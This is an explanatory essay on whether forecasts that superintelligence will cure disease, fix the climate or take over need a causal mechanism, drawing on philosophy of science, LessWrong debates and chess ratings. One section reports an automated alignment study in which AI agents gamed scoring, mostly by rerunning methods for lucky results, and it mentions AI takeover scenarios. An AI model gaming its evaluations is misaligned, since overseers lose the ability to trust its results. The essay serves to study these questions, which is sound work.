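# Do claims that greater intelligence will solve a problem need a causal mechanism?

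## What is claimed for greater intelligence, and what a mechanism is

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on the inference that because machines will become more intelligent than people, some large result will follow, such as an end to disease, an answer to climate change, or the loss of human control over the world. Before accepting this, critics want to know what the machine would do, with what equipment and against what obstacles. Defenders reply that people often predict an outcome correctly without knowing the steps that lead to it. The dispute is partly about AI and partly about whether anyone can know that one thing causes another without knowing how, which philosophers of science have long debated.

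The heads of AI companies often make the hopeful version of the claim. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, writes in the company's *The Future is for Everyone* that he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, set out to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and that "now with advances in AI we expect this will be possible much sooner".

A sceptical draft book chapter, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, describes the fearful version of the claim, that a superintelligent machine would be "incomprehensible to us and uncontrollable by us" and could cause human extinction. Stiennon (2026), a former member of the technical staff at OpenAI, thinks it likely that developers will not have "ironed out" the faults in alignment algorithms in time, in *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%*. ("Principals" are the people on whose behalf a system acts.)

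One person can hold both views. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that most people underestimate both the upside of AI and how bad its risks could be. Both claims rest on the same premise about ability, but the fearful one also needs the premise that the machine's aims would differ from those of its makers. Stiennon's worry bears on that extra premise.

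### Three readings of the claim

Someone who expects a superintelligent machine to cure cancer may mean that enough intelligence will produce a cure, whatever laboratories, money or time are available. They may mean only that the machine would make a cure more likely or bring it sooner. Or they may mean that a cure requires greater-than-human intelligence along with other inputs, in which case the machine might exist without a cure ever being found.

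Different evidence counts against each reading. A single case of a highly intelligent agent that failed because it lacked something else refutes the claim that intelligence is sufficient. Such a case is only weak evidence against the claim that intelligence raises the chances of the result. Testing that claim requires comparing how often the result occurs with more intelligence and with less, other things being equal. A case in which people got the result without the extra intelligence refutes the claim that it is necessary.

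Speakers switch between these readings, sometimes within a minute. In Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026), the host Tristan Harris introduces the argument that superintelligent AI will "be able to cure cancer". In the clip that follows, Amodei makes the weaker claim that AI "will help us cure cancer", which could be true even if AI were only one input among many. Harris's guest, the physician Emilia Javorsky, argues that the promise that superintelligence will cure cancer fails under scrutiny. Yet as Center for Humane Technology describes her views, she also believes that AI could be revolutionary for medicine if people build it the right way. She could be right to reject the claim in Harris's wording and still agree with most of Amodei's.

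Zuckerberg's sentence is about speed, so it fits the reading that intelligence raises the chance of solving a problem. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave an unqualified version of the claim that intelligence is sufficient when he wrote in 2005 that "world hunger and poverty will be solved". *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* sets that line beside the computer scientist Ernest Davis's complaint that some writers take great intelligence to entail "virtual omnipotence".

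### Definitions that settle the matter too early

The definition of intelligence that best suits these claims is the ability to find actions or answers that reach a goal across many kinds of problem. A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is close to the standard definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost any field, from social skills and wisdom to creativity in science.

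*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* objects to a common, looser definition of intelligence, the ability to have goals and act in pursuit of them, because amoebas and even thermostats would qualify. Requiring the ability to solve many kinds of problem excludes the thermostat. Defining intelligence by success alone is worse, because it makes the forecast true whatever happens. If intelligence is simply the power to achieve one's goals, then a sufficiently intelligent machine with the goal of curing cancer will cure it, whatever the facts about cancer, because a machine that failed would not have been sufficiently intelligent.

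To avoid this problem, one can measure intelligence on something other than the result in question, such as mathematics or programming, and then claim that a machine that scores highly there would also cure cancer. That claim is worth arguing about because it could be false. A further objection from the same chapter is that intelligence has many dimensions. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees rely on very different capacities, and without a theory that connects these capacities, skill in one is poor evidence of skill in another. This objection weakens inferences from a few tests to everything else. It has less force against superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, because he stipulates superiority in nearly every field. The open question is then whether anyone can build such a machine.

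### What a mechanism is, and how much of one to ask for

A causal mechanism is the chain of intermediate steps by which a cause brings about an effect. Philosophers of science usually describe mechanisms in terms of parts. *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, minimally defines a mechanism as parts that act and interact in an organised way and so produce a phenomenon. One of its examples is the greenhouse effect. Visible and ultraviolet light from the sun passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth. Because the Earth is much cooler than the sun, it radiates energy mainly as infrared. Carbon dioxide, methane and some other gases absorb infrared, so heat cannot easily escape, and adding more of these gases warms the planet.

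A mechanism can involve chance, so asking for one is not asking for certainty. Every mechanism is also the mechanism of a particular phenomenon. Anyone who asks how AI would cure most diseases first has to settle which diseases are meant and whether prevention counts, since the steps that lead to a vaccine may have little in common with those that lead to a cancer drug.

The strictest demand on a forecaster is to supply every step in the causal chain. Philosophers call leaving out nothing relevant "Salmon completeness", after Wesley Salmon, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if explanations had to meet this standard, science would arguably never have explained anything. Biologists accept "DNA makes RNA makes protein" because they can fill in each step when they need to. They call for more work when an account has gaps that nobody can yet fill. Such an account is a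 mechanism sketch, and *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) warns that "filler terms" can hide details. "The AI discovers a cure" is a mechanism sketch in which "discovers" is the filler term.

A much lighter demand is for one way the result could come about. This is called a how-possibly account, and the idea goes back to William Dray's *Explaining Why and Explaining How* (1957). In Dray's example, a radio announcer at a baseball game described a long fly ball that was going to hit high up on the fence, then reported that the centre fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high could not see how. The fielder had run up a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform at the back of the field. Learning about the ladder removes the listeners' reason for thinking he couldn't have caught the ball, though it does not show that he was bound to catch it. *How to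 Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes this kind of account from merely demonstrating that a thing is possible. A photograph of the catch would demonstrate that it was possible but leave the listeners as puzzled as before.

Dray's listeners already had good reason to believe the catch had happened, but a forecaster can't assume the event will happen. Before the event, a how-possibly account answers the objection that there is no way to do it, but gives little indication of how likely the event is. The route it describes may be possible but very unlikely, and there may be many other routes that nobody has described. So neither finding a flaw in one story of an AI takeover nor fixing it shows whether the forecast is right.

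A critic can also grant that a machine could do most of the work and ask only about the bottleneck, the input whose shortage limits the result however plentiful the others are. Zuckerberg points to a possible bottleneck when he hopes that people's direct involvement will "expedite trials to match the pace of invention", which suggests that trials of new treatments are slower than the invention of them. A defender would then need to explain how more intelligence would shorten the trials or let medicine do with fewer of them, but would not need to describe the discovery of a single drug. This is probably the best request to make of a forecast, because it is far easier to meet than the demand for every step, and the answer bears on when the problem could be solved as well as whether it could be.

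### Causes that scientists accept without a mechanism

Scientists do not always require a mechanism. A doctor can explain a case of lung cancer by pointing to smoking, without describing what smoke does to a cell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes explanations that give the causal history of an event from explanations that describe the inner workings of a system, and naming one factor that made the difference may be enough for a causal history. "It will succeed because it is more intelligent" therefore has an acceptable form for an explanation, though it could still be false.

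Aspirin is the standard example of a cause that people trusted long before they understood it. *From plant extract to molecular panacea* (Wood, 2015) begins the story with Edward Stone, an English clergyman who reported in 1763 that powdered willow bark had relieved fevers in around fifty people. Stone's reasons for trying it were weak by modern standards. The bark tasted bitter, like the Peruvian bark that people took for malaria, and willows grow in damp ground, which fitted his maxim that remedies lie close to the causes of disease. Chemists at the German company Bayer produced a stable form of the compound in 1897, and the company began selling it as Aspirin in 1899, according to *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*. Its action remained uncertain until 1971, when John Vane and his colleagues showed that aspirin inhibits cyclooxygenases (COX), the enzymes the body uses to make prostaglandins,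 which play a part in inflammation. By then, doctors and patients had used the drug for 72 years. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* dates the molecular explanation even later, to the mid-1970s.

The explanation was still useful. One form of the enzyme, COX-1, is present in the stomach lining, which helped explain why aspirin can upset the stomach. Chemists went on to design drugs that block only the other form, COX-2. As Wood recounts, those drugs increased heart attacks and strokes, and most of them left the market. The mechanism was correct as far as anyone had traced it, but drug designers had not allowed for the balance between two products of these enzymes, one that promotes clotting and one that prevents it.

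People could trust aspirin without knowing its mechanism because they had a record of the same drug in very many patients. No such record exists for superintelligence. The aspirin example is good evidence that a causal claim can be justified without knowing the steps involved, but it gives much weaker support to a claim about a cause that no one has yet observed.

Some philosophers of medicine set a stricter standard. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that establishing a causal claim typically takes evidence both that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism connects them. They worry that a correlation alone may be spurious. Regions with more storks may have more births, for example, even though storks don't cause births. The discovery that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes ulcers fits the Russo-Williamson thesis. Statistics linked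 the bacterium to ulcers, and researchers also had evidence of how it could survive in the hostile environment of the stomach.

Howick (2011) objects directly in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, arguing that tightly controlled trials are often sufficient on their own. Besides aspirin, he cites general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation, a treatment for tremor in advanced Parkinson's disease. Doctors used both although researchers could not say with any certainty how they worked. He thinks insisting on a mechanism has led to deaths. Ignaz Semmelweis had comparative evidence that antiseptic procedures would reduce deadly fevers after childbirth, but his colleagues rejected it, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it.

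Mechanisms can also mislead. Howick describes the case for giving women hormone replacement therapy to protect the heart. Oestrogen seemed to lower blood fats, widen blood vessels and reduce clotting, and a study comparing 2,656 women on the therapy with 3,437 who did not take it found that those on it had lower mortality from all causes except cancer. But a randomised trial published in 2002 suggested that women on the therapy were more likely to die of heart disease and stroke. Some researchers have since argued that the benefit is real for women in their fifties, but Howick takes the trial to show that the therapy is probably harmful for women over 60.

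Williamson replied, in correspondence that Howick prints, that the thesis asks only for evidence that a linking mechanism *exists*, and that a randomised trial could supply it. Howick suspects that this is circular, because the trial would support the mechanism only on the assumption that every effect has one. If Williamson is right, the thesis does not require someone forecasting what AI will do to name the steps, and critics who want them named need another argument. Howick's view would allow good trials to replace a mechanism, but nobody can run a trial of a machine that does not exist. The nearest substitute is evidence of what smaller differences in ability have achieved, among people and among existing machines. *Taking the Russo-Williamson thesis seriously in the social sciences* (2022) reports that philosophers also disagree about whether the thesis applies outside medicine, which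 matters here because winning arguments and taking power are social achievements.

People take three positions on the claim that greater intelligence will solve a problem. Some critics hold that the claim is empty until someone names the steps between thinking and the result. Their opponents hold that one can predict where a process will end without predicting its steps. Others accept that intelligence helps, but hold that experiments, time and resources limit how much.

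## The view that the claim is empty until the steps are given

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), doctors examine a candidate for their profession. The chief physician asks why opium makes people sleep. The candidate answers that it contains a "dormitive virtue", a power that puts the senses to sleep, and the chorus declares him worthy to join them. Philosophers still use the phrase for an explanation that merely renames what it is supposed to explain. The candidate's answer would not help a doctor choose a dose, find a similar drug or wake a patient who had taken too much.

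Some critics think that when people say a machine will cure cancer "because it is superintelligent", the word "superintelligent" adds nothing to the forecast, since all anyone knows about this power is that it is supposed to produce the cure. Critics can hold this view without thinking the forecast is false.

### Deleting "intelligence", or replacing it with "magic"

"The Futility of Intelligence", by XiXiDu, a pseudonymous writer on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, states the complaint most fully. It adapts "The Futility of Emergence" (2007), in which the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected to people who call something "emergent" as if that explained it. XiXiDu kept the argument and much of the wording but replaced "emergence" with "intelligence". The choice was pointed, since Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the view that one can predict what a superintelligence will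 achieve without knowing how it will do so.

XiXiDu accepts the statement that a machine is thinking about how to sort a list, provided the speaker goes on to name the procedure, such as quicksort. Quicksort picks one item, puts the smaller items on one side and the larger ones on the other, then repeats this within each side. Anyone who knows this can work out how much longer a list of twice the length will take. They could not work it out from "The machine sorted the list by thinking", which is the kind of explanation that XiXiDu says has "no moving parts".

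XiXiDu offers two tests for spotting such explanations. The first is to delete "intelligence" from a sentence and check whether its prediction changes. Take the forecast that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so take over the world. Without the reference to intelligence, the forecast is that the AI will invent nanotechnology and so take over the world, and a listener would expect the same events. The second test is to replace "intelligence" with "magic". A forecast that superhuman intelligence will use the internet to gain control of physical machinery becomes a forecast that superhuman magic will do so. He thinks the two versions convey the same amount of knowledge.

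One commenter noticed a weakness in the deletion test. The test works on the nanotechnology example because that sentence already includes the step. Someone might instead forecast that the AI will take over by doing something no human could foresee. Very few unforeseeable actions lead to world power, so the AI would need some ability to find the ones that do, and "intelligence" is a name for that ability.

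The test also rejects good explanations. If an engineer says that a bridge will collapse because its cables have rusted through, one can delete the mention of rust and still predict a collapse. The reason matters because it has implications for other cases, such as that a bridge with sound cables would stand. A fairer test is to replace the word with "magic". Replacing "rust" with "magic" would lose a lot, because people know how rust weakens steel and can inspect a cable for it. To pass this test, "intelligence" has to add some knowledge beyond the result it is meant to explain.

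### Powers with no known limits

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related argument about magic in MIT Technology Review in 2017. He imagines bringing Isaac Newton to the present day and handing him an iPhone. The phone plays church music that Newton knows, shows him his own annotated copy of the *Principia*, does arithmetic very quickly and lets him talk to people on the other side of the world. Newton had no scientific understanding of electricity, so it would not occur to him that the phone needs charging, and he might suppose that it will work forever, as a prism does. Since it can make light without fire, he might also wonder whether it can turn lead into gold.

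Newton doesn't know how the phone works, so he can't tell what its limits are. Brooks thinks people are in the same position with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world. When he doubts that AGI is dangerous, others tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. "That is not an argument", he writes. If nobody knows a technology's limits, its admirers can suppose that it is powerful enough to overcome any obstacle, and no evidence can count against them.

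Newton could also underestimate the phone by failing to guess most of what it can do. In an example from Brooks's own article, the American military built the GPS satellites to deliver munitions precisely, and they now help to synchronise the electrical grid, a use that nobody imagined at the start. Not knowing how something works is a reason to be less sure about its effects, whether one expects them to be large or small. Some of Brooks's evidence is also out of date. He observed that software able to label a photograph of people playing Frisbee could not say whether a person can eat a Frisbee, a question that current chatbots answer easily. But his objection to arguing from unknown powers does not depend on how good software was in 2017.

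Reviewers have made the same charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. In his review, the geneticist Preston Estep uses the cartoon in which a scientist's blackboard proof contains the step "then a miracle occurs" and a colleague suggests being more explicit there. This complaint is milder than Brooks's, because an author could answer it by filling the gap. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* reprints a harsher response from Mechanize, a company whose critics, by its own account, say its work will destroy the world.

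"Unfalsifiable" is slightly too strong a word for the book's forecast, which would be wrong if people built a superintelligence and survived. But nobody can run this test in time to use the result. Steps can be tested earlier, which is a better reason for critics to ask for them than the claim that the forecast is empty without them. If a takeover story requires a machine to design working nanotechnology, then repeated failures by very capable machines at simpler chemistry would count against the story long before anyone had to decide whether to risk building a superintelligence.

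### The cheetah and the general

The best reply to XiXiDu came from Yvain, the LessWrong name of the blogger Scott Alexander, who compared "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start, lazy opponents and cheating, even though it doesn't describe the cheetah's muscles or metabolism. In the same way, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" rules out larger armies, better weapons and luck. Yvain adds that nobody faults a history of the First World War for not starting with the electrons in Gavrilo Princip's brain.

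By this standard, even Molière's candidate said something informative. If opium has a dormitive virtue, the sleep comes from the drug and not from the patient's expectations, so a chemist knows where to look for the cause. The answer is still poor because it stops too soon. Another commenter compared "intelligence" with the term "iron ore" before modern chemistry. People could describe the rocks and say that iron came out of them, but they could not explain why. They still needed the term if they wanted iron.

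A commenter who thought XiXiDu had overreached still defended part of his case, arguing that the rival causes in Yvain's example are not equally easy to measure. One can count soldiers before a battle and put the numbers into a simulation, and one can measure technology by rates of fire or the speed of supply lines. Tactical ability is much harder to quantify, except by making generals fight each other repeatedly. Speed can be measured without a contest, because one can time a cheetah running alone. If winning is the only evidence that a general is intelligent, then "he won because he was intelligent" is nearly as empty as saying that opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue.

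Luck is also easy to mistake for ability. The same commenter imagines a general who has won four apparently even battles in a row and attributes this to genius. Chance alone would give one in sixteen equally good generals this record, since (½)⁴ = 1/16. Yvain answered that if skill and luck were equally likely initially, there is now a 93% chance that the general is skilled. That is about right if a skilled general always wins (the exact figure is 16/17, or 94%), but it depends heavily on the starting assumption. If a proportion *p* of generals always win and the rest win half the time, the probability that a general with four straight victories is exceptional is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/16). If one general in a hundred is exceptional, this is only about 14%.

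Investors face the same problem. The commenter describes companies that start several funds, advertise the ones that happen to do best and quietly close the failures. A customer who sees only the surviving funds will overestimate the managers' skill.

Yvain suggested looking for evidence away from the battlefield, such as the general's marks at West Point, his skill at chess and what other generals thought of his tactics. Someone else recommended writing down detailed predictions beforehand, because lucky guesses rarely match the details. These suggestions are sensible, but they assume that ability carries over from one field to another. The critic doubted this, arguing that commanding an army and playing chess require largely different knowledge.

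Yvain defends general ability by considering much larger differences in intelligence. A dog would make a terrible general, mathematician or chef, and reading Clausewitz's *On War* to it would not make it a better general. He argues that greater intelligence improves performance at nearly everything up to the human average, and he sees no reason to expect the improvement to stop there.

The critic illustrated one possible reason with checkers (draughts), which ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly. A person of ordinary intelligence who had a complete solution to the game could draw with any opponent, however intelligent, because the opponent would have no better moves to find. Similarly, if people already do a job nearly as well as anyone could, a superintelligence cannot do it much better. So the claim that it would do better implies that people have missed patterns or options in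 the job. That is very plausible for curing cancer but false for some other problems, such as predicting a fair lottery.

XiXiDu's charge therefore applies to anyone who offers only the word "intelligence", but not to someone who has measured a system's ability on other tasks, can show that such ability usually carries over, and has reason to think the problem leaves room for improvement.

### The claim that AI will fix the climate

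Critics usually demand the steps from people who predict disaster, but the demand applies equally to people who predict success. In 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, listed "fixing the climate" among the achievements he expected from AI, along with establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes him and criticizes such forecasts for offering very little explanation of how superhuman abilities would solve the problem.

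Unlike with cancer, people already know some of the steps that would work against climate change, such as burning less coal, oil and gas. The chapter argues that such problems persist partly because solving them requires massive coordination among many parties who habitually act in their own short-term interest. A solution would also have to be morally acceptable to everyone and achievable with the time and resources available, and the chapter allows that no such solution may exist.

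A forecaster who says "AI will fix the climate" could mean that AI will invent an energy source so cheap that people adopt it out of self-interest, or that it will find a way to get governments to cooperate. The claim doesn't specify which, though the first would need evidence from engineering and the second evidence from politics. According to the chapter, a superintelligence might find a cheap remedy that is easy to put into practice, but there is a significant chance that it would not.

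The missing explanation matters more when people use the forecast to justify harm today. The chapter cites a 2024 news report in which Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, favoured going all in on AI data centres because "we are never going to meet our climate goals anyway". Someone who proposes to accept more emissions now in return for a later remedy needs to estimate how likely the remedy is and when it would arrive, and a how-possibly account provides neither estimate.

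### The claim that AI will solve alignment

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend them to have. Some researchers hope to hand much of this work to AI and have begun trying it, so there is evidence to consider as well as forecasts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme produced the study.

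For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would propose a training method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests of the fault, and the agent posted the score for the others to see and build on. The monitor barred methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used test data. The scoring program disqualified any method that made the small model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

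The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A perfect result is 1, so a model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean, across tests, of the share of the gap closed. This mean drops to zero if even one test shows no improvement, so the agents could not succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the rest.

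Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, each of whom had up to eight hours. These ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. But the researchers could not try out an idea and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison.

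Choosing the best of 150 noisy scores raises the problem of the lucky general again, and some agents tried to exploit it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a higher score, which one agent called "just a lottery" in its written reasoning. The unseen test offers some protection against this kind of luck. So does Petri, an auditing tool that uses simulated conversations to bring out bad behaviour in a model, because the researchers did not use its results to choose the methods. Under Petri, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault.

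Another trial more closely resembles the hoped-for process in which each generation of AI aligns a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The result is impressive, but the successor was only slightly stronger (158 against 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability), and the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to correct.

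For faults that people have already identified and can measure, the study supplies the missing steps, which are ordinary. The agents read the literature, tried things and kept what worked. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on published work. Fast, easily obtained feedback may have mattered as much as the agents' intelligence. The study cannot separate the two because it compared agents that had many attempts with people who had one.

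Anthropic's blog gives the study a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which leaves out an important restriction in the paper's title, "well-characterized". Before the agents can start, someone has to discover a fault and devise a test for it. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults may be too new or too rare to have a test. Others may appear only when a model works on a task for days, which would make it impractical to try hundreds of remedies. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. After an earlier experiment of this kind, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing the evaluations.

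A test can also measure the wrong thing. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, where the scores that agents tried to raise often didn't reflect what the task was meant to achieve. The work was also hard to check by hand. Each project produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often misunderstood what had happened.

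The largest gap concerns problems with no reliable test, such as how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect automated research on such problems to contain undetected systematic errors. Training pressure would leave mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Some solutions might rest on arguments that people cannot evaluate, and having more agents check them might not help much, because agents with the same training may make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must first train agents to do this hard-to-check work reliably, and the leading proposals for doing so have their own difficulties. Anyone who says that AI will solve alignment still has to explain how people would recognise a correct solution.

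## The view that an outcome can be predicted without its steps

Yudkowsky argues in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* that people can know where a process will end without knowing any of the steps it will take. His example is a passenger being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the driver's turns but still expects to arrive, and would be just as confident if the journey had started on the other side of town. If Yudkowsky is right, someone who forecasts that a machine will cure cancer may be making a good forecast even if they can't say how the machine will do it.

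The essay's other example is a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and Mr G, a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky does not play well enough to tell their skill apart. To guess Kasparov's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, and he would guess the same move if Mr G were in that position. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore does not change the moves he predicts, which seems to support XiXiDu's suspicion that "intelligent" adds nothing to a forecast.

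Yudkowsky answers that the belief is about the final position. Every finished game is a win for Kasparov, a draw or a win for Mr G. Each outcome covers a vast number of final positions. Yudkowsky has no idea which position will appear on the board, but he puts most of the probability on those where Kasparov wins. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts there. Someone who gives Kasparov a 70% chance of winning and Mr G a 5% chance has made a definite claim, because a series that Mr G won easily would count heavily against it.

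Such a forecast requires some knowledge of the agent. The passenger doesn't need to know the route or the city, but does need to know that the driver wants to get to the airport, knows the city and can plan well enough to get there. Knowing only that the driver is intelligent isn't enough, because a brilliant driver who had arrived in the city the day before and had no map might well reach the airport too late for the flight.

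*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the reference site Arbital, develops the argument. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it. The article's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Suppose a beginner plays against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, writes down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 legal moves, the beginner can give each one 5%. These probabilities would be accurate on average but useless for choosing a move. Now suppose a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using the beginner's probabilities.

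The beginner makes the same predictions about both programs' next moves, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a decent chance against RandomBlue, which moves at random. An unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one. Deep Blue plays whichever move it rates most likely to win, so if it plays one that the beginner thought unlikely, its search has probably found something the beginner missed.

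This is a good answer to XiXiDu's test of replacing "intelligence" with "magic". The beginner knows no more about one program's moves than about the other's, but knowing that one program chooses its moves to win, and does so well, is enough to change the forecast of who will win.

### Putting a number on the forecast

Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument on the website for their 2025 book, in answer to the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* They replace Kasparov with Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. They would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but they can easily predict that it would beat them. They argue that as AIs that act in the world get smarter, their exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that they will "reach whatever destination they were steering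 toward".

For chess, one can calculate how confident to be. The Elo system, named after Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past results. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), from the international chess federation, gives the formula for a player's expected score in one game:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_self) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of ½. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that a player rated 400 points above an opponent should be ten times more likely to win. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

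*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* gives estimated ratings of about 1,100 for its author, the blogger titotal, and 3,549 for Stockfish 14. The gap is 2,449 points, which gives titotal an expected score of about 1 in 1.3 million, since 10^(2,449/400) is roughly 1.3 million. If titotal never won, that would mean about one draw in every 660,000 games.

The calculation uses no information about moves and doesn't require the two players to have met. Ratings connect them through a chain of opponents, and the formula assumes that the advantages along the chain multiply. Nobody has checked that assumption by having amateurs play Stockfish millions of times, and titotal calls the estimates "somewhat crude for very large skill differences". FIDE reports that even results between human players did not follow the probabilities in its handbook until it compressed the ratings in March 2024. An older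 edition of FIDE's regulations describes the formula only as a close approximation to the official tables. The true figure could easily be one in 100,000 or one in ten million, but the predicted winner is the same either way.

The forecast becomes less certain when the weaker player is also very good, so a forecaster who knows which side is stronger still has to choose the right class of outcomes to predict. Crowder (2018) describes a match of 100 games in which AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish's supporters complained that the fixed time of one minute per move favoured AlphaZero. AlphaZero's score of 64% corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points. A forecaster who predicted that AlphaZero would win every game would have been wrong in 72 of them, while one who predicted only that it would not lose would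 have been right in all 100.

### Coins, pinballs and thermostats

Many processes with unpredictable paths and predictable ends involve no intelligence. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of tossing a fair coin. Nobody can predict a single toss, yet in 1,000 tosses there is a 95% chance that the number of heads will be between 469 and 531. Another reader compared Kasparov to a pinball machine. The research group AI Impacts calculates that it is impossible in principle to predict a pinball's path for more than about 12 bounces, but everyone knows that gravity will bring the ball to the hole at the bottom.

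One commenter replied that someone who knows the probability of each bounce can work out from those probabilities alone that the ball will reach the bottom. The probabilities that an onlooker gives to each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict that he will win, as RandomBlue illustrates. The onlooker also has to know that Kasparov is trying to win.

A second reply was to imagine changing the obstacles. If someone blocks the hole or raises it above the table, the ball comes to rest somewhere else. The psychologist William James drew the same contrast in *The Principles of Psychology*, in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going round it. Romeo, finding a wall between himself and Juliet, climbs over it. He changes his path to reach a fixed end, while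 the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet or not depending on accidents.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* uses this idea to define an optimizing system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. A driver fits this definition because he turns round after a wrong turn. A series of coin tosses has no such correction. If the first ten tosses all come up heads, later tosses are no more likely to come up tails, so the expected total stays five heads higher than it was at the start.

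A third reader found none of this remarkable. If he sets his thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Engineers call such devices control systems and understand them well.

The thermostat example supports Yudkowsky because it shows that predicting an outcome without its steps is common and reasonable. But the prediction depends little on calling the system intelligent. It is reliable because people know which disturbances a thermostat can correct, such as a cold night, and which it can't, such as a broken boiler. A person in the same room could deal with the broken boiler by borrowing a heater. Greater intelligence widens the range of obstacles an agent can get around, but predicting its success still requires knowing whether the obstacles ahead fall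 within that range.

### When the forecast fails

Even perfect play may not win a game of checkers or noughts and crosses. A child who has learned the right replies in noughts and crosses can draw with any opponent. A commenter on titotal's chess experiment points out that this includes AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. Arbital accepts that its argument may fail in a domain this simple if the domain is also closed off from outside interference.

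The drive to the airport can fail for similar reasons. If the only bridge is closed, the friend will miss the deadline however well he drives. His skill and local knowledge matter more than usual if he can use another bridge instead, because he has to find the way there. A driver with a flat tyre may also lose to a far worse driver whose car works.

These cases suggest four conditions for a sound outcome prediction:

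1. The forecaster knows what the agent is trying to achieve.
2. The agent has a record of success at that kind of task, against that kind of obstacle.
3. The end state is reachable from the present situation in the time available.
4. The agent doesn't start with a handicap too large for its skill to overcome.

Yudkowsky's essay states the first condition. Instead of the second, it says the driver should plan well and know the city, but a passenger usually learns this from the driver's record. It doesn't mention the last two conditions, but an ordinary drive to the airport nearly always meets them.

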